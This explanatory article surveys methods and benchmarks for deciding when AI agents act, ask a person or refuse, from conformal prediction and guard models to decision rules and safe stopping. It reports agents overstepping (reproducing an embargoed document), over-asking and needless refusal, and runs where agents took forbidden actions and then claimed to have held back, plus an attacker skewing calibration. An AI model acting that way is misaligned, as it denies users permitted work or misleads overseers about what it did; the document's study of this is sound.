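Conformal prediction turns a model's uncalibrated scores into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that applies conformal prediction to robots. In one example, a robot must put a bowl in a microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter.

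The method can be adapted to the branches example as follows:

1. The developer collects 99 past requests whose right action is known. For each one, the model proposes several candidate actions and gives each a probability.
2. The developer scores each request as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
3. To include the right action 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.75.
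4. When a new request arrives, the agent keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.
5. If exactly one candidate remains, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If the user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the model might assign a probability of 0.55 to deleting merged branches on the user's machine, 0.35 to deleting branches on the server and 0.10 to archiving them. Two candidates pass the cutoff, so the agent asks. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first would pass, and the agent would act without asking.

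The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the original scores, in which case the set contains the right action. In general, with N past requests and an acceptable miss rate of ε, the developer takes the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will leave more candidates in the set, so the agent will ask more often.

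Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on physical robots. The robots succeeded at close to the target rates and needed less human help than with simpler ways of building the set. The tests date from 2023 and relied on much older language models, but developers still use the technique.

The 90% is an average over all requests, so it can hide a high failure rate on the unclear ones. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are routine and 20 are ambiguous. If the set contains the right action for 78 of the routine requests and 12 of the ambiguous ones, the method meets the guarantee but fails on 40% of the ambiguous requests. The average also includes requests where the agent asks a person. If the agent acts alone on 50 of the 100 requests and all ten misses are among them, it is wrong 20% of the time when it acts. The guarantee also counts every miss equally, as Chow's rule does.

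### When the guarantee lapses

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. It fails if new cases differ systematically from the ones used for calibration. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting the cost and carbon emissions of agents, gives an example. A threshold calibrated on short conversations and then applied to long ones reached 98.8% coverage instead of the intended 90%, which meant that the system was needlessly rejecting work. A shift in the other direction would have let through more mistakes than the operator had agreed to.

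Updating the threshold as results came in brought coverage back to 90.0%. This technique, adaptive conformal inference, loosens the threshold after a miss and tightens it after a success. It requires prompt feedback on whether each set contained the right answer. An agent that deletes branches may not get that feedback until a colleague complains.

Another remedy gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meaning of prompts. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, its method came closer to the intended coverage than the standard method did. But reweighting doesn't help if nothing in the calibration data resembles the new case.

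The guarantee can fail even when the requests stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines models that developers calibrate one at a time and then deploy in groups, where each model can read the others' answers. Those answers change the model's scores, so the threshold set during calibration no longer fits. An attacker who controls one of the agents can cause this deliberately. Reweighting the requests doesn't help, because the change is in the scores.

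### Training a guard to recognise unclear cases

A developer can train a guard model on examples of actions that an agent should ask a person about, rather than infer doubt from a general model's scores. Chen and colleagues did this with Safety Sentry, a small model that labels each action an agent proposes as "execute", "ask" or "refuse".

Fourteen patterns define which actions an agent should execute, ask about or refuse. The agent should execute actions such as reading data or making a single contained change. It should ask, for example, when a detail is missing, several targets match, authority is doubtful or an assumption about the current state is unchecked. It should also ask before taking a single irreversible action with a large effect. It should refuse actions such as leaking data, destroying audit records or stealing passwords, whatever the user wants.

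The researchers collected examples by having an agent carry out tasks on working copies of business software, such as a ticketing system and a password manager. The agent did not judge whether each step was safe. They added examples from five public benchmarks, bringing the total to 9,203 steps. Two language models labelled every step independently, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The researchers also checked the labels of all 1,436 steps in the test set, and trained the guard on the other 7,767.

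Safety Sentry chooses between "execute", "ask" and "refuse" using the token probabilities of the three labels. If "refuse" is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", then executes if the result reaches a threshold and asks if it doesn't. For example, probabilities of 0.55 for "execute", 0.35 for "ask" and 0.10 for "refuse" give a ratio of 0.55/0.90, or about 0.61, so Safety Sentry asks at a threshold of 0.68 and executes at 0.50. Operators can change the threshold without retraining the model. The threshold with the lowest combined rate of over-asking and under-asking was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for the ticketing system.

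That method of choosing a threshold gives the two error rates equal weight, so it would not suit an operator for whom one error is worse than the other, as in the previous section. The rule also leaves out the probability of "refuse" whenever another label is more probable. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.91, so the guard executes at any of these thresholds despite a 45% chance that it should have refused.

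Chen and colleagues compared Safety Sentry with 18 other models. The table shows the strongest general models and the model from which they trained Safety Sentry. The last column shows the share of actions labelled "refuse" that each model refused.

| Model | Accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
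| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.5% | 7.4% | 28.7% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |

Training on labelled examples clearly helped the small model, but the comparison favours it. Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of examples of when these researchers think an agent should act and when it should ask, while the other models had only a prompt. Part of its 18-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 therefore comes from learning how these researchers label cases.

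The researchers kept one email service, Mailu, out of the training data, so results there give a better idea of how Safety Sentry performs elsewhere. It was 85.4% accurate on Mailu, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of nine actions out of 198. Its under-asking rate rose only to 7.7%, but its over-asking rate tripled to 16.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 under-asked on 20.5% and over-asked on 11.5%.

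The under-asking rate was also not always as low as 5%. The rate was 16.0% when Chen and colleagues retrained the guard by the same method, and it ranged from 5.5% to 14.7% in another test where the guard reviewed the actions of different agents. An operator should measure the rate on its own agent before relying on the published figure.

Safety Sentry was better than the general models at accounting for what a particular user had said. The researchers built pairs of cases in which adding a note about the user changed the right answer, such as a note that the user had already approved a routine action. With the note added, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, while Safety Sentry's fell from 88.4% to 87.0%. In a separate test with contradictory or outdated notes, Safety Sentry was 81% accurate and had an under-asking rate of 12%.

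The guard took 1.57 seconds per step on one graphics processor, while the agent took 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3, an older guard that only labels content as safe or unsafe, took 0.15 seconds.

### Do agents stop without a guard?

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents notice for themselves that they should not proceed. Their benchmark, AGENTABSTAIN, has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs by one change that makes proceeding wrong, such as an ambiguous instruction or a constraint that contradicts another, so the agent must refuse or ask instead of acting. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

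The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but held back on only 59% of those where they should have.

Ambiguous instructions and conflicting constraints were among the harder categories. With ambiguous instructions, the models passed about 39% of pairs on average, and the best, GLM-5, passed 53%. With conflicting constraints, the average was 33%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 69% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%, but no other model exceeded 44%. The models completed 90% of the tasks with consistent constraints but stopped on only 41% of those with conflicting ones. Each category has between 30 and 39 pairs and every model tried each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

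In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant fact. Some agents even mentioned the fact. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then reproduced the contents. Something must therefore make the agent stop after it detects a problem, such as a separate program that holds the action once the agent has flagged it.

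The agents weren't more careful with tasks that would alter data, either. They refused or asked in 63% of those tasks and in 62% of the tasks that only called for a report. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, an agent took the forbidden action or delivered the forbidden report and then claimed to have held back. An operator who counts refusals by reading the agent's messages would record those runs as successes.

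### The same operation with and without permission

A guard could do well on many tests by learning that some operations, such as refunds, usually call for caution. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a guard might see a refund while the employee has the authority to issue it, and the same refund after a manager has withdrawn that authority. Each of the 50 scenarios has two contexts in which the operation is allowed and two in which it is forbidden.

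In one test, eight guard configurations judged 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. Two of them, Qwen3.5-27B with a reasoning step and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 correctly. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard, which checks text against fixed categories of harmful content, allowed every lawful request and 72 of the forbidden ones. A refund fits none of those categories, whether or not the employee still has authority.

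Formal access policies from public software examples were harder for some of the same models. On 1,215 requests under these policies, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. Its one wrong approval let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. GPT-OSS Safeguard was right 84.2% of the time, and most of its errors were denials of requests the policies permitted (174 of 767). Requiring both models to approve a request eliminated the one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

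Jing and colleagues also found that a guard may block an action only because its output is unreadable. When they had the smaller Qwen3.5-9B explain its decisions in a structured format, it let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but only 22 of the blocks were real denials. In the other 58 cases, the system blocked the action because it could not read the model's badly formed output. The model also completed only 10 of the 80 lawful requests. When the researchers forced it to produce valid output, it completed 71 lawful requests and still let through no forbidden ones. In repeat runs with more random variation, it let through between 0 and 6 forbidden requests. An operator should therefore log unreadable verdicts separately from denials, since a high block rate may only mean that the guard is broken.

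### Rules that depend on one another

Real policies have exceptions and conditions. A team might forbid deleting other people's branches, make an exception for branches whose owners have left the company, and require written approval if the branch contains released code. To know whether the policy settles a case, the agent has to work out which of these rules apply and how they combine.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations between users and chatbots, not on agents' actions. Each of 1,000 conversations came with three written policies, and the model had to list exactly which rules the conversation broke. The first policy had independent rules, about 16 on average. The second added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. The third expressed a similar structure in invented terms, so the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training.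 The table gives the share of conversations for which each model found the exact set of broken rules.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This measure is strict, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Counted rule by rule, GPT-5.5's answers differed from the correct ones by 15% on the policies with exceptions. Still, misreading a single exception can lead an agent to delete a branch it should have left alone.

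Most models' errors on these policies involved exceptions. A model often applied an exception because a phrase resembled it, overlooking details that showed the exception didn't hold. The model then treats the action as clearly permitted, so nothing prompts it to ask a person. Checking one rule at a time, with the related rules already gathered, raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's score from 2.0% to 42.3% and GPT-5.5's from 35.3% to 51.5%. An operator can do some of this work in advance by storing each rule with its exceptions.

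### What the labels leave out

These benchmarks need a correct answer for every case, and their makers get one by assuming that careful annotators will agree. But when annotators disagree about a case, the rule may not settle it.

Chen and colleagues report 92% human agreement on their checked test labels, which is close to Safety Sentry's accuracy of 91%. It is therefore hard to tell how many of its errors are mistakes by the guard and how many are reasonable disagreements about whether to ask. Liu and colleagues had three annotators review a sample of 100 pairs, and each annotator rated between 94% and 98% of them well designed. These ratings support the test as a measure of cases where one response is right, but they don't show how agents handle cases where people would disagree.

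Jing and colleagues' three security experts agreed unanimously on 186 of 200 contexts and settled the other 14 by discussion. They also wrote notes on how they interpreted 67 of the contexts. Two remained unresolved under a strict reading, because the text did not say whether the person who gave the approval had the authority to give it. The benchmark labels both as lawful, so a guard that stopped to ask who gave the approval would have lost credit. All eight guards allowed both.

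Zhang and colleagues went further and removed any case that their reviewers found ambiguous. They have no human scores for comparison, so nobody knows how often trained people would identify exactly which rules were broken.

An operator who wants to test an agent on unclear cases could have several people label the operator's own cases separately, without discussing them afterwards, and keep the disagreements. If two of three people would let the agent delete a branch and the third would not, "ask" is probably a better label than the majority's answer.

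## What should the agent do when it has no probability it can trust?

The thresholds in the earlier sections require a single probability, and an agent doesn't always have one. Suppose a model's votes suggest that an instruction is 99% likely to be clear, but only 70% of the few similar instructions on record were clear. The agent may only be able to conclude that the probability is between 0.70 and 0.99. Or it may have five readings of the phrase "shared work" and no way to judge how likely each one is.

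Decision theorists call a range of possible probabilities an imprecise probability. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) uses the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. There are several rules for choosing an action in this situation, and they can lead to opposite choices.

### Three rules that disagree

Suppose a robot receives an instruction that is either clear or unsafe, and it has no time to ask. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, the losses in Derner's matrix give an expected loss of 20(1 − p) for executing it and 4p for refusing. The robot knows only that p is between 0.70 and 0.99.

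The worst-case rule chooses the action with the lowest maximum expected loss. The maximum is 6 for executing, when p is 0.70, and 3.96 for refusing, when p is 0.99, so the robot should refuse. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* compares this to a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability that hurts the player most.

Regret is the difference between an action's loss and the loss of the best action available under the same probability. At p = 0.70, executing loses 6 and refusing loses 2.8, so executing has a regret of 3.2. At p = 0.99, refusing loses 3.96 and executing loses 0.2, so refusing has a regret of 3.76. Under the regret rule, the robot should take the action with the lowest worst-case regret, which is executing.

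The robot could also pick a best guess and minimise its expected loss as usual. At the midpoint, 0.845, the robot should execute.

| Rule | Execute | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least worst-case loss | 6 | 3.96 | Refuse |
| Least worst-case regret | 3.2 | 3.76 | Execute |
| Least expected loss at the midpoint | 3.1 | 3.38 | Execute |

The worst-case rule compares losses that can't occur together, because p can't be both 0.70 and 0.99. An agent following the rule refuses in order to avoid a loss of 6 at p = 0.70, even though refusing needlessly gives up almost 4 if p is 0.99.

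In this example, the regret rule always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as a best guess. Under both, the robot executes when the midpoint is above 5/6, its usual threshold when it can't ask. A best guess elsewhere in the range can give a different answer. At 0.80, for instance, executing loses 4 and refusing loses 3.2, so the robot should refuse. The regret rule doesn't need a best guess, but it depends on the ends of the range. If the lower end were 0.65 instead of 0.70, the robot would refuse under the regret rule too.

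The robot can reduce its worst-case regret further by choosing at random. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that randomising can balance the regret from two possible mistakes when neither action is better throughout the range. Here, executing 54% of the time would reduce the worst-case regret from 3.2 to about 1.7. But an operator would have trouble explaining to an injured person that the robot had chosen at random.

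Other rules can return several actions. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) describes one called E-admissibility, which keeps every action that is best under at least one of the possible probabilities. Executing and refusing both qualify, so the rule doesn't choose between them. But the agent can infer that the best choice depends on something it doesn't know, which is a good reason to ask a person if there is time.

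All three rules would lead the robot to ask if it could do so without delay. The loss for asking in Derner's matrix gives a worst-case loss of 1.3, a worst-case regret of 0.81 and a loss of about 1.16 at the midpoint, each lower than the corresponding figures for executing and refusing. The choice of rule therefore matters most when nobody is available to answer.

### The price of obeying every reading

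An agent can apply the same rules to a set of readings by treating each reading as a separate decision problem. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret for a set of problems whose rewards may differ. It compares a plan with the best plan for each problem and takes the largest shortfall.

With safety rules, it is tempting to do something simpler and take only those actions that every reading permits. This is safe if one of the readings is correct, but it can rule out a great deal of useful work. Suppose each reading permits 90% of useful actions. How many actions survive depends on how much the readings overlap:

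| Readings | Same actions forbidden | Independent | No overlap in what they forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |

The middle column is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of readings. In the last column, each reading forbids a different tenth of the actions, so ten readings together forbid all of them.

If an agent may take only the actions that are allowed under every reading of a rule, adding a reading can never permit more actions, and a far-fetched reading can rule out as many as a plausible one. An agent that finds readings by sampling a language model will therefore tend to become more restrictive as it takes more samples. An operator can measure this effect by checking a log of past useful actions against each reading and counting how many are allowed under all of them.

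Robotics researchers use a similar method when they are unsure how a robot will move. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample a finite number of models of a robot's motion and require a plan to satisfy the safety constraints under all of them. This approximates a worst-case calculation that is too hard to do exactly. They proved that, under certain conditions, the robot is very likely to stay safe while it learns, and tested the method on physical robots. However, the method addresses uncertainty about how the world behaves rather than about what a rule means.

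### Rules that leave something out

The true rule may also be missing from the agent's instructions because the person who wrote them didn't foresee the situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for reward functions, which are formulas that score a robot's behaviour. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to encounter lava, so her formula has no penalty for it. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive into the lava.

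Inverse reward design treats Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write formulas that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The probability that a designer writes a given formula is assumed to be proportional to exp(βV), where V is the true value, to the designer, of the behaviour the formula produces in the training environment, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing formulas.

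The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the formula to what Alice might have wanted. Her training environment had no lava, so a formula that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, and the robot can't tell which she meant. So it samples several possible reward functions and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them, which usually means going around the lava.

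Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. Their robot avoided lava more often than one that followed the formula literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. Their robot had to work backwards from squares already classified, which made it harder to tell which rewards were uncertain.

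The paper does not prove that its method guarantees safety. The robot must know the training environment, and its set of possible reward functions must include a reasonable approximation of the true one. The robot also never asks anyone questions, although the researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important in future work.

They also found that worst-case planning depends on what the agent counts as zero. Suppose deleting a branch is worth 10 under one reading and 2 under another, while archiving it is worth 4 and 3. The worst-case rule archives the branch, because archiving is worth at least 3 and deleting could be worth only 2. But if the agent subtracts the value of deleting under each reading, deleting is worth 0 under both and archiving is worth −6 and 1. The worst-case rule then deletes the branch, although the situation is the same.

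The regret rule doesn't have this problem because it compares actions only within the same reading. The worst-case regret is 1 for deleting and 6 for archiving, whatever the agent counts as zero. An operator who prefers the worst-case rule has to choose a reference point deliberately. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, the robot will tend to stay there when it is very unsure.

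### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent that can hand control to a mentor doesn't have to stop whenever it is unsure. A mentor is a person, or a program already known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that uses a mentor and plans for the worst among its plausible models of the world.

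The agent ranks its models from most to least probable and keeps them in that order until their combined probability exceeds a set level, β. (This β is unrelated to the one in inverse reward design.) If four models have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.03 and β is 0.95, the agent keeps the first three. It then finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. A higher β makes the agent more cautious because it considers less likely models.

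The agent picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to the probability it assigns each one. It defers if, under those models, the mentor would achieve more than the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world models include the true one, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's actual behaviour, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. However, they give no formula for how quickly this happens, so an operator can't use the theorem to estimate how many questions the agent will ask in its first year.

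Their main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses an imaginary world identical to the real one, except that all rewards drop to zero forever once the event occurs. The agent can't rule this world out from anything it observes before the event. If the agent still considers it plausible, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. The chance that the protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave this world. If w is 0.01, for example, a β of at least 0.9995 keeps that chance at or below 5%.

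The theorem applies to good and bad events alike. It can stop the agent from being the first to delete a colleague's branch, but it would also stop the agent from fixing a fault that the mentor had never fixed. And once the mentor has deleted a colleague's branch for a good reason, that event has a precedent, so the theorem protects only against narrower events, such as deleting a colleague's branch without permission.

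The agent also takes far too much computation to run, except with very simple sets of models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a successor that has a simpler design but can't be computed exactly. Its real rewards are between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, for some large number L. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that it could gain little from trying anything new and could lose a great deal. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

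Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning never triggers an event that a short program could recognise unless a mentor has triggered it first. To learn from its mentors, the agent hands control to them at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Each handover lasts several steps, and handovers slowly get longer. Ebtekar and Cohen also give a fixed limit on the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety, however long it runs.

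That limit could still be very large, because it is proportional to L, and the L that the theorem requires doubles with each additional bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. Protecting against a disaster that is complicated to describe could therefore require a lot of help.

In both designs, the mentor only has to know a safe action. A person who approves or rejects an agent's plan has the harder job of recognising what is wrong with it. An operator who wants guarantees closer to these could have the reviewer show the agent what to do, instead of only saying yes or no.

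### How much help does it take to avoid a catastrophe?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a different model, in which a single mistake can be irreparable. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities across all the actions it takes. An agent that is 99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 steps.

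The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it the right action for the current situation. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can apply what it learns to similar situations, which they call local generalisation. For example, if the mentor would archive a particular branch, archiving a nearly identical branch should be almost as safe. The assumption limits how much the risk can increase as situations become less alike.

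Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, though the mentor might never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where learning the right action in one tells the agent nothing about the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks gets no help in most regions, so it has to guess, and the risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

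The second theorem also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. In that case, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking falls to zero. The agent takes the action it predicts the mentor would take, but asks if the situation is too different from every past case in which the mentor chose that action. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

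That work considers only how to avoid catastrophe, which an agent can sometimes do by achieving very little. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions can't be undone. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts separately, so an agent that ruins its situation early gets no credit for making the best of it afterwards. Under similar assumptions, the average gap in reward between the agent and the mentor and the rate of asking both fall to zero.

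How quickly the rate falls depends on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 paper. The table shows what share of a million steps this would be, ignoring all other factors in the formulas:

| Measurements per situation | 2024 result | 2025 result |
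|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These figures come from worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask much less. But they show how little the theorems guarantee for complicated work. With ten measurements, the 2025 formula doesn't fall to 1% until the agent has taken 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of past examples so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

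The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. All of these models, including those with pessimistic agents, assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. They count the agent's questions but include no penalty for waiting for an answer.

### Learning a constraint that nobody wrote down

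In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards while keeping harm below a limit. The usual approach gives the agent a harm score for each action and a maximum total score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where nobody has written down the constraint, so the agent has to infer it from people's preferences.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train an agent on examples of experts doing a task safely. The agent can see the rewards but not the costs. Their method has to balance imitating the experts against pursuing higher rewards through steps that may be unsafe. The examples alone can't fully determine the right balance, because an expert may have avoided an action for safety or had no use for it.

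An agent can also start with a course of action it knows is safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the agent has one that stays strictly below every safety limit. If the agent doesn't know how far below, it repeats that course of action until it has measured the margin accurately enough to try other things. It can therefore begin without asking anyone. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be to list old branches without deleting them, but listing them won't show whether the user meant to authorise a deletion.

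### Can caution leave an agent with nothing to do?

The usual objection to worst-case rules is that some terrible outcome is nearly always possible, so a cautious agent will never do anything. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of an investor who isn't sure whether an asset will tend to rise or fall. Under the worst-case rule, the investor should never invest, even if they think a rise is more likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a similar problem with their robot, which would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

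This objection applies less to the regret rule because the rule counts a missed gain as a loss. But in the investment example, a policy based on regret relied too heavily on early returns and failed to adapt when the market changed. An agent that has settled on one reading of a rule could similarly miss a change in how the team applies it.

The regret rule does not always favour action either. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026), a study of economic policy, identifies conditions in which doing nothing is the only best choice under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule. Acting on the best estimate as if it were exact also has drawbacks. In two simple models, a cautious rule that allows for error in the estimate did much better than doing nothing across most possible cases, and its worst-case performance was often close to the best achievable.

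An agent can also become less cautious as it learns. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies agents that value each action at its worst case over a set of probabilities, but learn from the results which sets fit the world. If the world turns out not to be hostile, an agent that learns well will on average earn at least about as much as the most favourable fitting set guarantees. But the agent needs feedback to learn, and it will rarely get any if it refuses every doubtful action.

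An operator can also decide how much weight to give the worst case. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, and *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) lists it among the rules that return a single action. For the robot with a probability between 0.70 and 0.99, executing has an expected loss of 6 at worst and 0.2 at best, while refusing has an expected loss of 3.96 at worst and 2.8 at best. The robot refuses if the worst case has more than about 56% of the weight and executes if it has less. The weight is a judgement about how much risk to accept, so the operator should set it before the robot faces an unclear instruction.

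## Is refusing or stopping always the safe choice?

Stopping is not always safe. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil, for example, endangers anyone nearby for as long as it stands still. Most of the calculations so far treat refusing as having a small, known loss. In Derner's matrix, refusing an unsafe instruction has a loss of 0. Engineers who build fail-closed systems make a similar assumption when they have a guard block everything it can't check. This assumption is reasonable for a coding agent that leaves old branches alone for another day, but it is wrong for the robot.

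Stopping is safe only if the system has a safe state, can reach it without doing harm, and can stay there until somebody decides what to do. The last condition limits how long the system can wait. A drone that has twelve minutes of battery left and needs four to fly home can hover for at most eight minutes while it waits for an answer.

Whether a state is safe can also depend on the circumstances. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, explain that engineers have traditionally treated robot safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions. This approach is much harder to apply to a robot that does many kinds of household or repair work, because nobody can list every circumstance that matters. Their example is switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. In an occupied building, it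 could trap people in a lift, even though powering off is a natural default for a faulty machine.

### Minimal risk conditions and runtime assurance

A driverless car can't stop whenever it is unsure, because it may be in the fast lane of a motorway. SAE International, which publishes the standard levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some risk remains. A car on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one stopped in its lane, but it needs working sensors and steering, and a gap in the traffic, to get there. If a fault has disabled the steering, stopping in the lane may be the best choice left.

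The car also has to start the manoeuvre while it still can. Runtime assurance is a family of designs in which a simple, thoroughly checked component supervises a complicated one that nobody can fully verify. The best-known is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller can do little more than bring it to safety. At short intervals, a switch checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety if the complex one ran for another interval. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over immediately.

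Suppose a delivery vehicle is moving towards an obstacle at speed v, can brake at a rate a, and may travel for a time t before the switch reacts. The simple controller has to take over when the vehicle is at least vt + v²/2a from the obstacle. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. A switch that runs ten times a second adds 1 metre, so the minimum distance is 11 metres. If the switch had to wait two seconds for a language model's output, the minimum would be 30 metres.

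Engineers then only need to prove that the simple controller can stop the vehicle from the limit, whatever the complex controller was doing. But the proof assumes that the vehicle has accurate readings of its position and speed, and that it is safe once stopped. Software agents rarely have such a formula, so somebody has to work out by hand the last point at which a task can still be safely abandoned.

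### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres) and severely injuring her.

The car was carrying out a safety procedure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains that the software was designed to minimise risk and disruption after a collision. A collision detection subsystem determined the response, which in many cases was to pull out of traffic and in others was to stay put. Cruise described the defect as the car pulling over when it should have remained stationary, and the recall covered the software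 in 950 vehicles.

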